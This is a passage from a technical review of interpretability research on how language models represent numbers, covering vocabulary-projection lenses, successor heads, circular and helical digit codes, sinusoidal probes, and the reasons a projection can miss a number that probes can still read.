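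Intermediate results also appear in much smaller models. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate result is 9. In 2,799 of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly, or about 64%, the intermediate result became the top logit-lens token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, near the end of the network. The team counted spelled-out forms such as "eleven" as well as numerals, to avoid missing results that appeared as words.

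In each of these cases, the number ranked first only after the layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, had added its output. Attention still mattered, because switching it off in certain earlier layers made the intermediate results appear less often.

The lens missed the intermediate result in the other 36% of prompts, which the model also answered correctly. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which could predict the intermediate result from the first layers onward. A sum is a linear function of its two addends, so a probe with access to both can do the addition itself, and its success doesn't show that the model had already done the arithmetic.

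Final answers are easier to find than intermediate ones. *All for One* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a mental arithmetic problem starts to appear reliably among the top three tokens at about layer 24 of 32. This is expected, because the logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output calculation, so a number the model is about to output must rank high by then. Numbers like 21 and 42 are better evidence about the projection, because the model never outputs them.

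### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Before any of this work, researchers had found number tokens inside language models by projecting the models' weights instead of their hidden states. The main example is *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023). Attention heads are the units in an attention layer that move information between positions. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that turn a token into the next item in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two".

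They did so by multiplying parts of the network together:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

From right to left, W_E gives each token its initial vector, MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to its input, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a table with a column for each input token and a row for each output token. If "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day in the "Monday" column, the head has incremented "Monday" correctly.

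Gould and colleagues found successor heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted a head as a successor head if it correctly incremented more than half of the tokens in a test set of numerals up to 200, number words up to twenty, ordinals, days, months and letters.

In the head's input in Pythia-1.4B, tokens whose positions in their sequences end in the same digit tend to share a direction. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". Subtracting the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the direction for 7 made the head produce "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numerals from 20 to 29. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller.

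Successor heads suggest why a vocabulary projection might recover a number given in the prompt less well than the number computed from it. A successor head's output is aligned with the unembedding directions, so a lens can read it, but its input only has to be in a form that the head can use. A head could therefore read "seven" and write "eight" without "seven" ever being prominent along its own unembedding direction. Nobody seems to have checked whether Claude answers the prompts in the number-word experiment this way.

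One can also split a token's score into contributions from each component, because the final hidden state is the sum of everything the layers have added. If one treats the normalisation as fixed, each component's contribution is the dot product of its output and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. A 2024 analysis on LessWrong, an online forum, did this for gemma-2b, a small Google model, on a single-digit addition with the answer 9. The MLP in layer 16 favoured 9 far more clearly than any other layer did.

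Most of that MLP's 16,384 neurons were inactive, and no single active neuron strongly favoured 9. One separated odd digits from even ones, another promoted 7, and a third suppressed 7. Two others had effects that rose and fell across the digits like a sine wave. Only the sum of these effects peaked at 9. A number can therefore project clearly even when no single neuron that contributes to it strongly favours it. This is one prompt, though, and the method measures only direct contributions to the final score, not how the answer would change if one of the neurons were switched off.

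Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to read the weights of transcoders, which are trained approximations of MLP layers in which each feature has one direction for reading and another for writing. In two-digit addition, one feature became active when either addend was between 80 and 85, and its reading direction lined up with the tokens for those values. Another became active when the sum ended in 95. It read from directions associated with numbers ending in 5 and with numbers near 95, and it wrote to tokens ending in 95. So at least some of the model's arithmetic components both read and write along directions that the lens associates with number tokens.

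### Do the numbers in the prompt project weakly?

Most of these cases fit the pattern suggested by the sum on Sonnet 4.5, in which numbers that the model computes or is about to say project well, while numbers given in the prompt project weakly. If this pattern held generally, it would explain the failed number-word swaps, and the result of the 192-trial experiment would have more to do with the numbers being inputs than with their being numbers.

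That sum is still the most direct support. Swapping 4 or 17 did not change the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the first addition takes place outside J-space. The attribution graph is partly consistent with this. Neither 4 nor 7 appears in it as a named item, but "seventeen" does, and it contributes to 21. So 17 was visible in the lens even though swapping it had no effect.

Timing could explain some of this. The team applied these swaps only in the upper half of the network. If the model had combined 4 and 17 into an early form of their sum by then, swapping them would have come too late, however the model represented them. The calculation uses the 7 last, and 7 is the only given number whose swap had an effect. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have partly fused "+7" into a single operation, as it did with doubling, for which no token exists. The experiment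 does not distinguish between these explanations.

Brauer and colleagues provide evidence against the pattern as a general rule. In another of their tasks, the prompt defines several variables with nonsense names and asks a question about one of them. In one example, the prompt sets a variable to 50, and the model has to compute the remaining values by doubling 50 to get 100, subtracting 21 to get 79, doubling again to get 158, and subtracting 29 to get 129. The team combined the logit-lens readings across layers and filler positions, using only questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. The middle value (79 in the example) was among the top two number tokens in 82% of cases. The value at each step, including the given starting value, was among the top ten tokens in 51% to 97% of cases.

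Combining many readings makes a number easier to find than in a single hidden state, so these rates are not comparable with the loadings in the swap experiment. Still, a number given in the prompt appears in at least half the cases, so it is not generally invisible. The errors are also evidence of this. In tasks where the model adds a number from the prompt to one it has retrieved, such as a famous person's age at death, the lens sometimes fails to rank the retrieved number first. In those cases, it often shows the number from the prompt instead.

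The other half of the pattern also has exceptions. When DeepSeek V3 adds two atomic numbers without filler, the sum is strong at the answer position but the two addends are weak. The prompt doesn't contain the addends, so the model must have retrieved them itself. With filler, they become easy to read at separate positions. The addends come from the same source in both conditions, but filler gives the model more positions to work with and lets it hold a number at one position before combining it at another.

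This suggests that recovering a number may depend more on whether the model currently holds it as a separate value at the position being read than on whether it was given or computed. In the Opus trace, the researchers read the last token, where the model forms 21 and 42. The 4 and the 17 enter at earlier positions, and the model need not copy them to the last one in a readable form before adding them. A comparison at only the last token would therefore be biased towards computed numbers even if the model represented both kinds the same way.

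The two available direct comparisons of given and computed numbers are both limited. The sum on Sonnet 4.5 tests both kinds of number by swapping them, but it is a single prompt. The variable task reads both kinds in each of many prompts, but the given value always comes first in the calculation, and the researchers did not swap values along individual lens vectors. No published experiment appears to give a number, such as 21, in one prompt, have the model compute it in another, and compare how well it can be read by projection or swapped at matching positions.

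## How hidden states encode numerical value

A vocabulary projection can find a number only if the number lies along some token's direction. A probe can also find it along other directions, because training selects whichever ones best predict the number. Researchers using probes have found that open models encode numbers in a surprisingly regular way, largely as positions on circles. There is less evidence on whether the models use everything a probe can read.

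### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, language models are more likely to answer 633 or 823, which are further off but still have only one wrong digit, than 831 or 834. A model that represented each number as a point on a line, and added with a little noise, should mostly miss by small amounts. Most of the errors that Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers were multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, and often not the last one.

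They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. If the model compared magnitudes, it should make far fewer errors when the hundreds digit differed than when the units digit did. The error rate was 6% for pairs that differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds.

These patterns suggest that the model stores each digit separately. To test this, Levy and Geva trained circular probes, which place a digit t in base b on a circle:

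circle_b(t) = [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

In base 10, the digits are 36° apart on a circle, so 7 is at 252°, the point (−0.31, −0.95), and 9 is next to 0. The probe is a two-row matrix that multiplies the hidden state to give a point in the plane. Least-squares training brings that point close to the digit's correct position on the circle, and the point's angle then gives the digit. With one probe for each digit place, one can reconstruct the whole number.

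Levy and Geva trained probes to read a number's digits in different bases from the hidden states of two models. The models were Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every number below 1,000, and Mistral 7B, which has one token per digit. They input each number up to 2,000 on its own and took the hidden state at the last token, using 1,800 numbers for training and the other 200 for testing. Averaged over the layers from layer 3 on, the base-10 probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%. Base-5 probes did better, but still much worse than base-10 probes.

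A base-9 or base-11 probe needs nearly the same angular precision as a base-10 probe, so the base-10 probe's better performance is good evidence that the code is organised around decimal digits. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 positions succeeded less than 1% of the time, but this is weaker evidence. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18° apart, so the probe would fail even if the model encoded magnitude quite well.

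The digit probes also worked to some extent on number words, which were not in their training data. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, their accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. So this model seems to convert number words into a form partly shared with numerals.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the hidden state of the number at layer 3. They reversed its components along the two directions of one digit's probe, which moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, adding 5 to it modulo 10. After an edit to the tens digit, the model should answer 325. It gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens and 15% for the units and hundreds, and about half of the answers were close. A comparable edit based on a linear probe produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

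These rates are low given how well the probes read the code. The edit was also strong, multiplying the reversed components by 19, roughly the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may keep other representations of the number, or that some of the information had already moved to other positions before layer 3.

### A helix with four circles

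Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles using a different method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and each model answered between 77% and 98% of them correctly.

They first recorded GPT-J's hidden states after its first layer for the numbers from 0 to 360. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, to the way these states change as the number counts up. It had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. (The peak at 2 disappeared when they included one more number, so they treated this analysis as preliminary.) For the numbers below 100, the direction along which the states varied most also increased almost in a straight line with the number. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

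h_a = C·B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. The matrix C has nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream, and the formula adds these directions together in the amounts given by B(a). A point that goes around a single circle while moving steadily along the line traces a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call their version with four circles a helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because that wave was strong and people write numbers in base 10.

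For the number 7, the values are:

B(7) = [7, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.90, 0.43]

And for 17:

B(17) = [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]

The six values in the middle are identical because both numbers end in 7. The numbers differ only in the linear term and the period-100 circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to 100 dimensions, then found C by linear regression at each layer. Because a formula with this many waves might fit almost anything, they ran two checks. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the remaining 20%, and a helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no effect on the model's answers.

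The main test was activation patching. They ran the model on a sum whose first number was different from a, replaced the hidden state at that number's token with the helix approximation for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer that is correct for a. For comparison, they also patched in the true hidden state, its first nine principal components (the nine directions of greatest variation), the four circles without the linear term, and a polynomial in a. The table shows how much of the true hidden state's effect each approximation restored in GPT-J, each at its best layer. A value above 100% means the approximation raised the score more than the true hidden state did.

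| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix restored 86% of the effect of the true hidden state, mostly through the circles. Deleting the helix directions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole hidden state at that token. This is much stronger evidence than the digit flips that a model uses the encoding.

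The helix does less well on division and multiplication, where the principal components do better. On division, a polynomial does equally well, so a smooth code for magnitude may matter more there. In the last task, the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix restores just 68% of the effect, so GPT-J evidently represents the number in some other form as well. That form could be a plain record of which token was in the input, since the task requires nothing more.

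### Addition by rotation

Numbers on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On the period-10 circle, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The sum is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. On the period-100 circle, 25.2° and 18° add up to 43.2°, the position of 12. The first circle gives the last digit of the answer, and the second distinguishes 12 from 2, 22 and so on. Researchers had already found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained only on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses it too.

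In their account, the model first represents each addend as a helix at that addend's token. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the answer tokens.

In patching tests, a nine-parameter helix for the sum described the last token's hidden state better at some layers than 27 principal components did. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gave 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs gave 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. The model could still do 80% of the sums when all but about 1% of its MLP neurons were held at their average values. The inputs to that 1% rose and fell with the same four periods as the helix.

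However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the MLPs compute cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), or something equivalent, which they must do to build the helix for a sum. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. That model encodes the addends as helices, but the helix for the sum explains less of what happens at the last token, so Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model probably uses a modified algorithm.

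A model may use circles because a line doesn't separate neighbouring numbers well enough for exact arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the model itself. For numbers spread over 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to confuse neighbours. A circle with only ten positions can tolerate much more noise because the positions are farther apart.

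GPT-J's mistakes resemble those that Levy and Geva found. When it answered a sum with a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in over 70% of cases. These errors are more likely to come from the final conversion to tokens than from a failure to carry. The answer scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right one also score highly. If the model were failing to carry, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, but they were not significantly so.

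### Why earlier probes missed exact values

Earlier linear probes had produced estimates that tracked the true number but were rarely exact. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that these errors came from the probes rather than from the models' representations. A linear probe outputs a single value and rounds it to the nearest integer, so it is right only when its error is below one half. It also ignores the periodic part of the encoding, where most of the precision is.

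They tested the vectors in each model's embedding table. A model has exactly one embedding for "42", and a lookup table could match it to the number without any knowledge of how the model encodes value. The meaningful test is therefore whether a probe can read numbers that were absent from its training data. Their sinusoidal probe gives each of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999 a score:

scores(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x)

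The probe uses a fixed table, S, of each number's values on a set of sine and cosine waves. W_in reduces the embedding x to 100 values, and W_out converts each number's wave values into the same 100 dimensions. The probe scores each number by comparing the two results, and the number with the highest score is the reading. Wave values can be calculated for any number, so the probe can still identify numbers that were not in the training data.

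The sinusoidal probe's accuracy on unseen numbers was nearly perfect for almost all the models, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It consistently beat linear, logarithmic and binary-digit probes. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings barely show the wave pattern and the probe decodes numbers from them poorly, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. It may encode numbers differently, or build up the usual pattern in later layers. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher assumed the wrong structure.

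Most of the same team then studied hidden states in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 700,000 passages containing quantities, measurements and times, including medical texts and recipes, whereas earlier studies had used isolated numbers or artificial sums. They also revised the probe so that each feature is a single sine wave with a learned frequency, height and starting point. Across six models from three families, these sinusoidal probes identified unseen numbers with over 90% accuracy in most cases and over 80% in nearly all. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers, where the information is spread over many more of the hidden state's dimensions.

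A probe trained at one layer usually worked at other layers too, again except for the first and last. Probes trained on all layers except one intermediate layer were close to 100% accurate on that layer. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text. The digit circles and the helix both come from artificial prompts, so they may not hold for natural text either.

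Štefánik and colleagues also compared their probe with the tuned lens, a vocabulary projection. They took long numbers that Llama splits into several tokens and tried to recover the earlier pieces from the hidden state at the last one. The probe identified the immediately preceding piece with 99% accuracy, though its accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. The tuned lens was right only about half the time for pieces up to two tokens back, and it could not recover earlier ones.

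The comparison is uneven because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's next token, while the probe is trained to predict the number itself. Comparing the lens's results for different kinds of token is more useful. The same type of lens could sometimes recover ordinary words from five tokens back, so numbers were harder to recover by projection than other words, as in the Claude experiment, which used a different model and lens.

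The sinusoidal probe can also read ordered words. Štefánik and colleagues trained it on the embeddings of all but one word in a set and tested it on the missing word. It typically identified 11 of the 12 months and 6 of the 7 days, but only 5 to 8 of the number words from "one" to "ten". The exact scores are unreliable because the training sets were so small. Still, months have a circular code in these models, and the month swaps in Claude partly succeeded. If Claude encodes months similarly, a circular code alone does not explain why number words projected so weakly.

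### A periodic pattern can be useless

Many of these studies looked for peaks in a Fourier transform, but *Convergent Evolution* shows that such peaks can mean little. It reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, including transformers, other kinds of language model, and word embeddings from the 2010s. The same peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved.

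They then tested whether a linear probe could use a number's embedding to predict the number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The remainder for 10 is the number's last digit. The models had about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Probes on the transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network, did no better than chance, although the LSTM's Fourier peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

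The paper proves that a peak is necessary for a linear probe to succeed but not sufficient. Its construction gives each number a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·⌊n/10⌋

Here ⌊n/10⌋ is the number without its last digit. Suppose A is 5. If B is 0.03, numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 fall between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 fall between 40 and 43, so cut-off points separate the last digits perfectly. If B is 31, then 7 is at 35 and 8 is at 40, but 11 is at 36 and 17 is at 66. The last digits are now mixed along the whole line, and a linear probe does barely better than guessing. The Fourier peak at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the averages for each last digit. The LSTM had a similar problem, with large differences among numbers that share a last digit.

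Several conditions affected whether the number classes became separable:

- Training data mattered most directly. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the peaks survived but the probes fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, κ modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. Shorter contexts and fewer numbers per context also lowered it.
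- Among architectures, transformers and two recent recurrent designs succeeded. The LSTM began to succeed once the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input as in the residual stream. Its κ then reached 85 modulo 2 and 39 modulo 10.
- The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, had a smaller effect that depended on the architecture. For the transformer, changing from AdamW to the newer Muon raised κ modulo 10 from 72 to 85. For Mamba-2, one of the recurrent designs, the same change lowered it slightly.
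- Tokenization decided the outcome when the models trained only on addition. Numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, led to nearly perfect probes. Numbers that fit in one token left them near chance.

The arithmetic can explain the tokenization result. When a sum spans several tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000 plus any carry, so training favors a periodic code. The task doesn't favor one when each number fits in one token, and the code that emerged in that case depended on the optimizer and the random starting point.

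Language models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters passed the probe test nearly perfectly for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, so this doesn't undermine the results on established models. But without the patching experiments, the Fourier peaks that first suggested the helix would have been weak evidence for it.

### The step from 9 to 10

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied distances between numbers to investigate whether models show something like categorical perception where numbers gain a digit. Categorical perception is psychologists' term for people's tendency to exaggerate differences across the boundary between two categories, such as two speech sounds.

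The study placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the cosine distances between their hidden states. It compared two descriptions of these distances. In the first, the distance between two numbers was the difference of their logarithms, so 4 and 8 were as far apart as 10 and 20. The second added a fixed amount to this distance when only one of the numbers was below 10. In six models from five families, the second description fitted better at every layer chosen for the main test. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as other steps.

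The improvement in fit was small. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the best correlation between the predicted and observed distances rose from 0.92 to 0.94. The improvement was much larger at the boundary between 99 and 100, where the corresponding correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.68. An artificial boundary at 15 made the fit worse. A boundary at the temperature where people start to call something hot instead of cold did not improve the fit either.

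Tokenization can't fully explain the jump between 9 and 10. Several of these models use one token for 9 and two for 10, but Llama uses a single token for each and still shows the jump. Cacioli attributes the rest to the change in written form. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw something related in GPT-J, where the main direction of variation breaks sharply at 100, although 99 and 100 are both single tokens.

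### Digits, circles and a line

These accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest, because the circle for the units digit is the same as the helix's period-10 circle. They do seem to disagree about the tens digit. On a circle for the tens digit, 20 and 29 share one point, and 30 is 36° further on. On the helix's period-100 circle, the numbers are evenly spaced, so 29 is much closer to 30 than to 20.

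Yet Levy and Geva's accuracies cannot easily distinguish the two. On a period-100 circle, the numbers from 20 to 29 occupy the arc from 72° to 104.4°. A probe that rotates every angle back by 16.2° places them between 55.8° and 88.2°, within the range from 54° to 90° that rounds to the digit 2. A tens-digit probe could therefore read a smooth circle perfectly if there were very little noise. The digit flips don't distinguish them either, because moving halfway round a period-100 circle adds 50 and so changes the tens digit by 5. The probe's errors would be better evidence, because on a smooth circle, most errors should occur for numbers ending in 0 or 9, which lie only 1.8° from the edge of their digit's range.

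The jump at 10 is harder to reconcile with a helix. If the two directions of each circle are perpendicular and equally long, the formula makes the step from 9 to 10 the same length as the step from 8 to 9. Encoding each digit separately would explain the jump, since two digits change at once, but then there should also be jumps at 20, 30 and every other multiple of 10. Cacioli tested something close to this with a control boundary at 150, where the tens digit changes from 4 to 5. The fit improved very slightly there, far less than at 100. So changing digits may have a weak effect and gaining a digit a stronger one.

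Several studies find a magnitude line, but its shape and importance differ between them. The line is roughly straight up to 99 in GPT-J, while Cacioli and some magnitude probes used a logarithmic scale. It seems almost unnecessary for exact addition, since removing it from the helix lowered the restored effect only from 86% to 82%. An approximate code could still be useful for estimates or comparisons, although the comparison errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B don't depend on how far apart the numbers are. The simplest interpretation is that models use several overlapping codes, and that different tasks depend on them to different degrees.

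### What the model uses

A probe can extract information from a hidden state that the model itself may not use. In Cacioli's experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a probe could separate one-digit from two-digit numbers perfectly at every layer of the main analysis. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that separates them changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16. The push had almost no effect in the middle and later layers, where the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers was most visible.

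From a test of only one model, Cacioli concludes that the layers with the clearest numerical structure are not the ones the model uses to make the comparison. Another possible explanation is that the model had already made the comparison by layer 16. Timing could also explain the failed swaps of 4 and 17 in Claude. Under either explanation, the code remains readable after the model has stopped depending on it for this task.

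Interventions that improve a model's answers are better evidence that it uses the encoded values. Kadlčík and colleagues found four tokens in Llama 3 1B whose embeddings their probe misread: 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted these embeddings until the probe read them correctly and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving those numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The experiment was small, but the adjustment did not optimize for correct arithmetic.

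Štefánik and colleagues did something similar with hidden states in three models. For every possible answer, they built an artificial vector that their probe read as that number. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they blended its hidden state with the vector for the correct answer. At the best layer and blending strength, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors, though the researchers had to supply the correct answer. They built the vectors only to produce the right reading on the probe, so later layers must respond to at least some of the directions that the probe reads.

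Together with the helix patching results, this is good evidence that several open models calculate with periodic number codes. The evidence is much weaker for number words such as "seven". Probes can often recover their values from hidden states, but nobody seems to have repeated the helix patching with words in place of numerals.

It is also uncertain whether different operations encode numbers in the same way, and knowing this would help distinguish a format mismatch from separate processing. Štefánik and colleagues could read numbers with one probe across many layers and kinds of text, which suggests a common format. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that addition and subtraction both use a helix-like representation, but they fitted a new matrix C for each task, so the two helices could lie along different directions in the residual stream.

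## How a projection can miss a number that is present

A vocabulary projection can give a low score to a number that a probe reads easily. This may be a measurement artefact, where the researcher captures only part of the information that lies along token directions, or a format mismatch, where no single token's direction matches how the model encodes the number. Several mechanisms could produce either problem. Researchers have measured a few of them on numbers, but the evidence for most is mathematical or comes from experiments with words other than numbers.

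### Several tokens for one number

If a model spreads its evidence for seven over several written forms, such as " seven" and "7", the resulting measurement artefact is larger when the forms' lens vectors are less similar. In an invented example, the part of the hidden state that represents seven has length one and is an equal mixture of four lens vectors, also of length one. If the four vectors are perpendicular, the hidden state's projection onto each (its inner product with that vector) is 0.5. Swapping " seven" for an unrelated " three" gives " three" a projection of 0.5 but leaves 0.5 on each of the other forms of seven, so later layers still receive more evidence for seven than for three. If each pair of vectors instead has a cosine of 0.5, the projection onto each is 0.79. The same swap then lowers the projection onto each of the other forms to 0.40 and raises the projection onto "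 three" to 0.79.

There is a little direct evidence that Claude's numbers spread over several tokens. In the attribution graph for (4+17)*2+7, Gurnee and colleagues built the node for 21 by grouping several lens vectors, including those for the fragment "twent" and for 26 and 29. Timing may explain some of this, because their procedure can pick a close but wrong token while a concept is still forming and the right one a few layers later. The evidence also comes from a single prompt and concerns a number that the model computed. No one seems to have published a similar breakdown for "seven".

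The team swapped groups of tokens in other experiments. To change a Chinese answer from "big" to "long", they exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". They altered Claude's character count by exchanging all ten numbers in the forties for those in the sixties. But in the 192 trials, they describe exchanging one pair of lens vectors at a time. A group swap might have worked better on number words, but nobody seems to have tried it.

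Someone who looks up only English number words could also miss a number that the lens shows clearly in another language. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, a post about a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, reports that the tokens describing the model's processing are often Chinese. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a logit-lens study, encodes each expected word with and without a leading space and keeps whichever version gives a valid first token. This avoids looking up a nonexistent token, but it doesn't add up the evidence across forms.

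### Numbers with no token of their own

A projection can miss a number because of a format mismatch. For example, none of the tokenizers described earlier has a single token for 12,345, so that number has no lens vector.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of token length using 126 questions, each requiring an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens did well at ranking single-token concepts in its top ten, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens did not help. Across 112 swaps, 53 of them between single-token concepts, swapping with the J-lens also changed the model's answer much less often when the concepts were longer. The template lens, which has vectors for whole words, did about equally well at every length, so the model represented the longer concepts too.

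Their examples are words and names, and they report no separate result for numbers. When the J-lens misses a long word, it often shows the first piece, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis", and a reader can guess the rest. Pieces of numbers are more misleading because they are usually numbers themselves. "Twenty" is a complete number and also the start of "twenty-one" through "twenty-nine". In a model with one token per digit, "3" could be the number three or the first digit of any of ten two-digit numbers or a hundred three-digit ones.

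Probes can still find these numbers. The nearly perfect remainder probes in *Convergent Evolution* also worked on numbers that take several tokens.

Small number words have lens vectors, so token length can't explain the failed swaps of those words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might represent a concept along a single direction that maps diffusely onto many tokens, which could explain these failures. They expect this to account for some of their failed interventions.

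### A direction that number tokens share

Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. *Probability Signature* (2025) gives the example of "/a", "/b" and "/c", which have highly similar embedding vectors and are followed by much the same tokens. It also links similarity between unembedding vectors to the contexts in which tokens occur. Number words share many contexts too, since "seven" and "three" can both come before "people" or "years". Their lens vectors may therefore have a large part in common, which roughly means "a number belongs here".

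Tokens that share features can have similar unembedding vectors. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a model trained on Sudoku, in which each output token places one digit in one cell. The vectors of tokens for the same digit in the same row had a cosine of 0.2, or 0.37 if the cells were also in the same box. The vectors of tokens with no such relation were nearly perpendicular.

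To see what sharing does to a swap, suppose that the source vector v_s and the target vector v_t both have length one. Let ρ be the cosine between them, and let p_s and p_t be the hidden state's projections onto them. The pseudoinverse then gives these coordinates:

c_s = (p_s − ρp_t) / (1 − ρ²)

c_t = (p_t − ρp_s) / (1 − ρ²)

The swap depends only on their difference, which simplifies to (p_s − p_t) / (1 − ρ). Putting this into the swap formula gives:

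h′ = h − [(p_s − p_t) / (1 − ρ)] (v_s − v_t)

The vector v_s − v_t has length √(2(1 − ρ)), so the size of the edit is:

|h′ − h| = |p_s − p_t| · √(2 / (1 − ρ))

The swap is a reflection. It reverses the component of the hidden state along v_s − v_t and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged, including whatever the two tokens share, so the hidden state keeps its length. At double strength, the edit is no longer a reflection, because it changes that component from x to −3x.

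Two invented cases show how much the edits can differ. The hidden state has length one in both, so the projections are also cosines:

| Source projection | Target projection | Cosine between the tokens | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.063 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.304 |

The source projection in the top row is half that in the bottom row, but the edit is only about a fifth as large. Most of the 0.10 comes from what the two tokens share, which the swap doesn't change. A loading can therefore overstate how much of a hidden state identifies a particular number.

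However, a large shared part doesn't explain the number-word result well, because it would raise the loading of number words, and their loading was the lowest of the four categories. Sharing also doesn't make a swap incomplete, because the reflection turns v_s exactly into v_t, whatever the cosine between them. In the top row, the coordinates are exactly 0.1 and 0, so the edit replaces all of the source with the same amount of the target. The edit is small because the two tokens are similar. If later layers identified the number from this part of the hidden state, the small edit should be enough to change the answer. When it isn't, the model probably identifies the number from something else, which suggests a format mismatch or separate processing.

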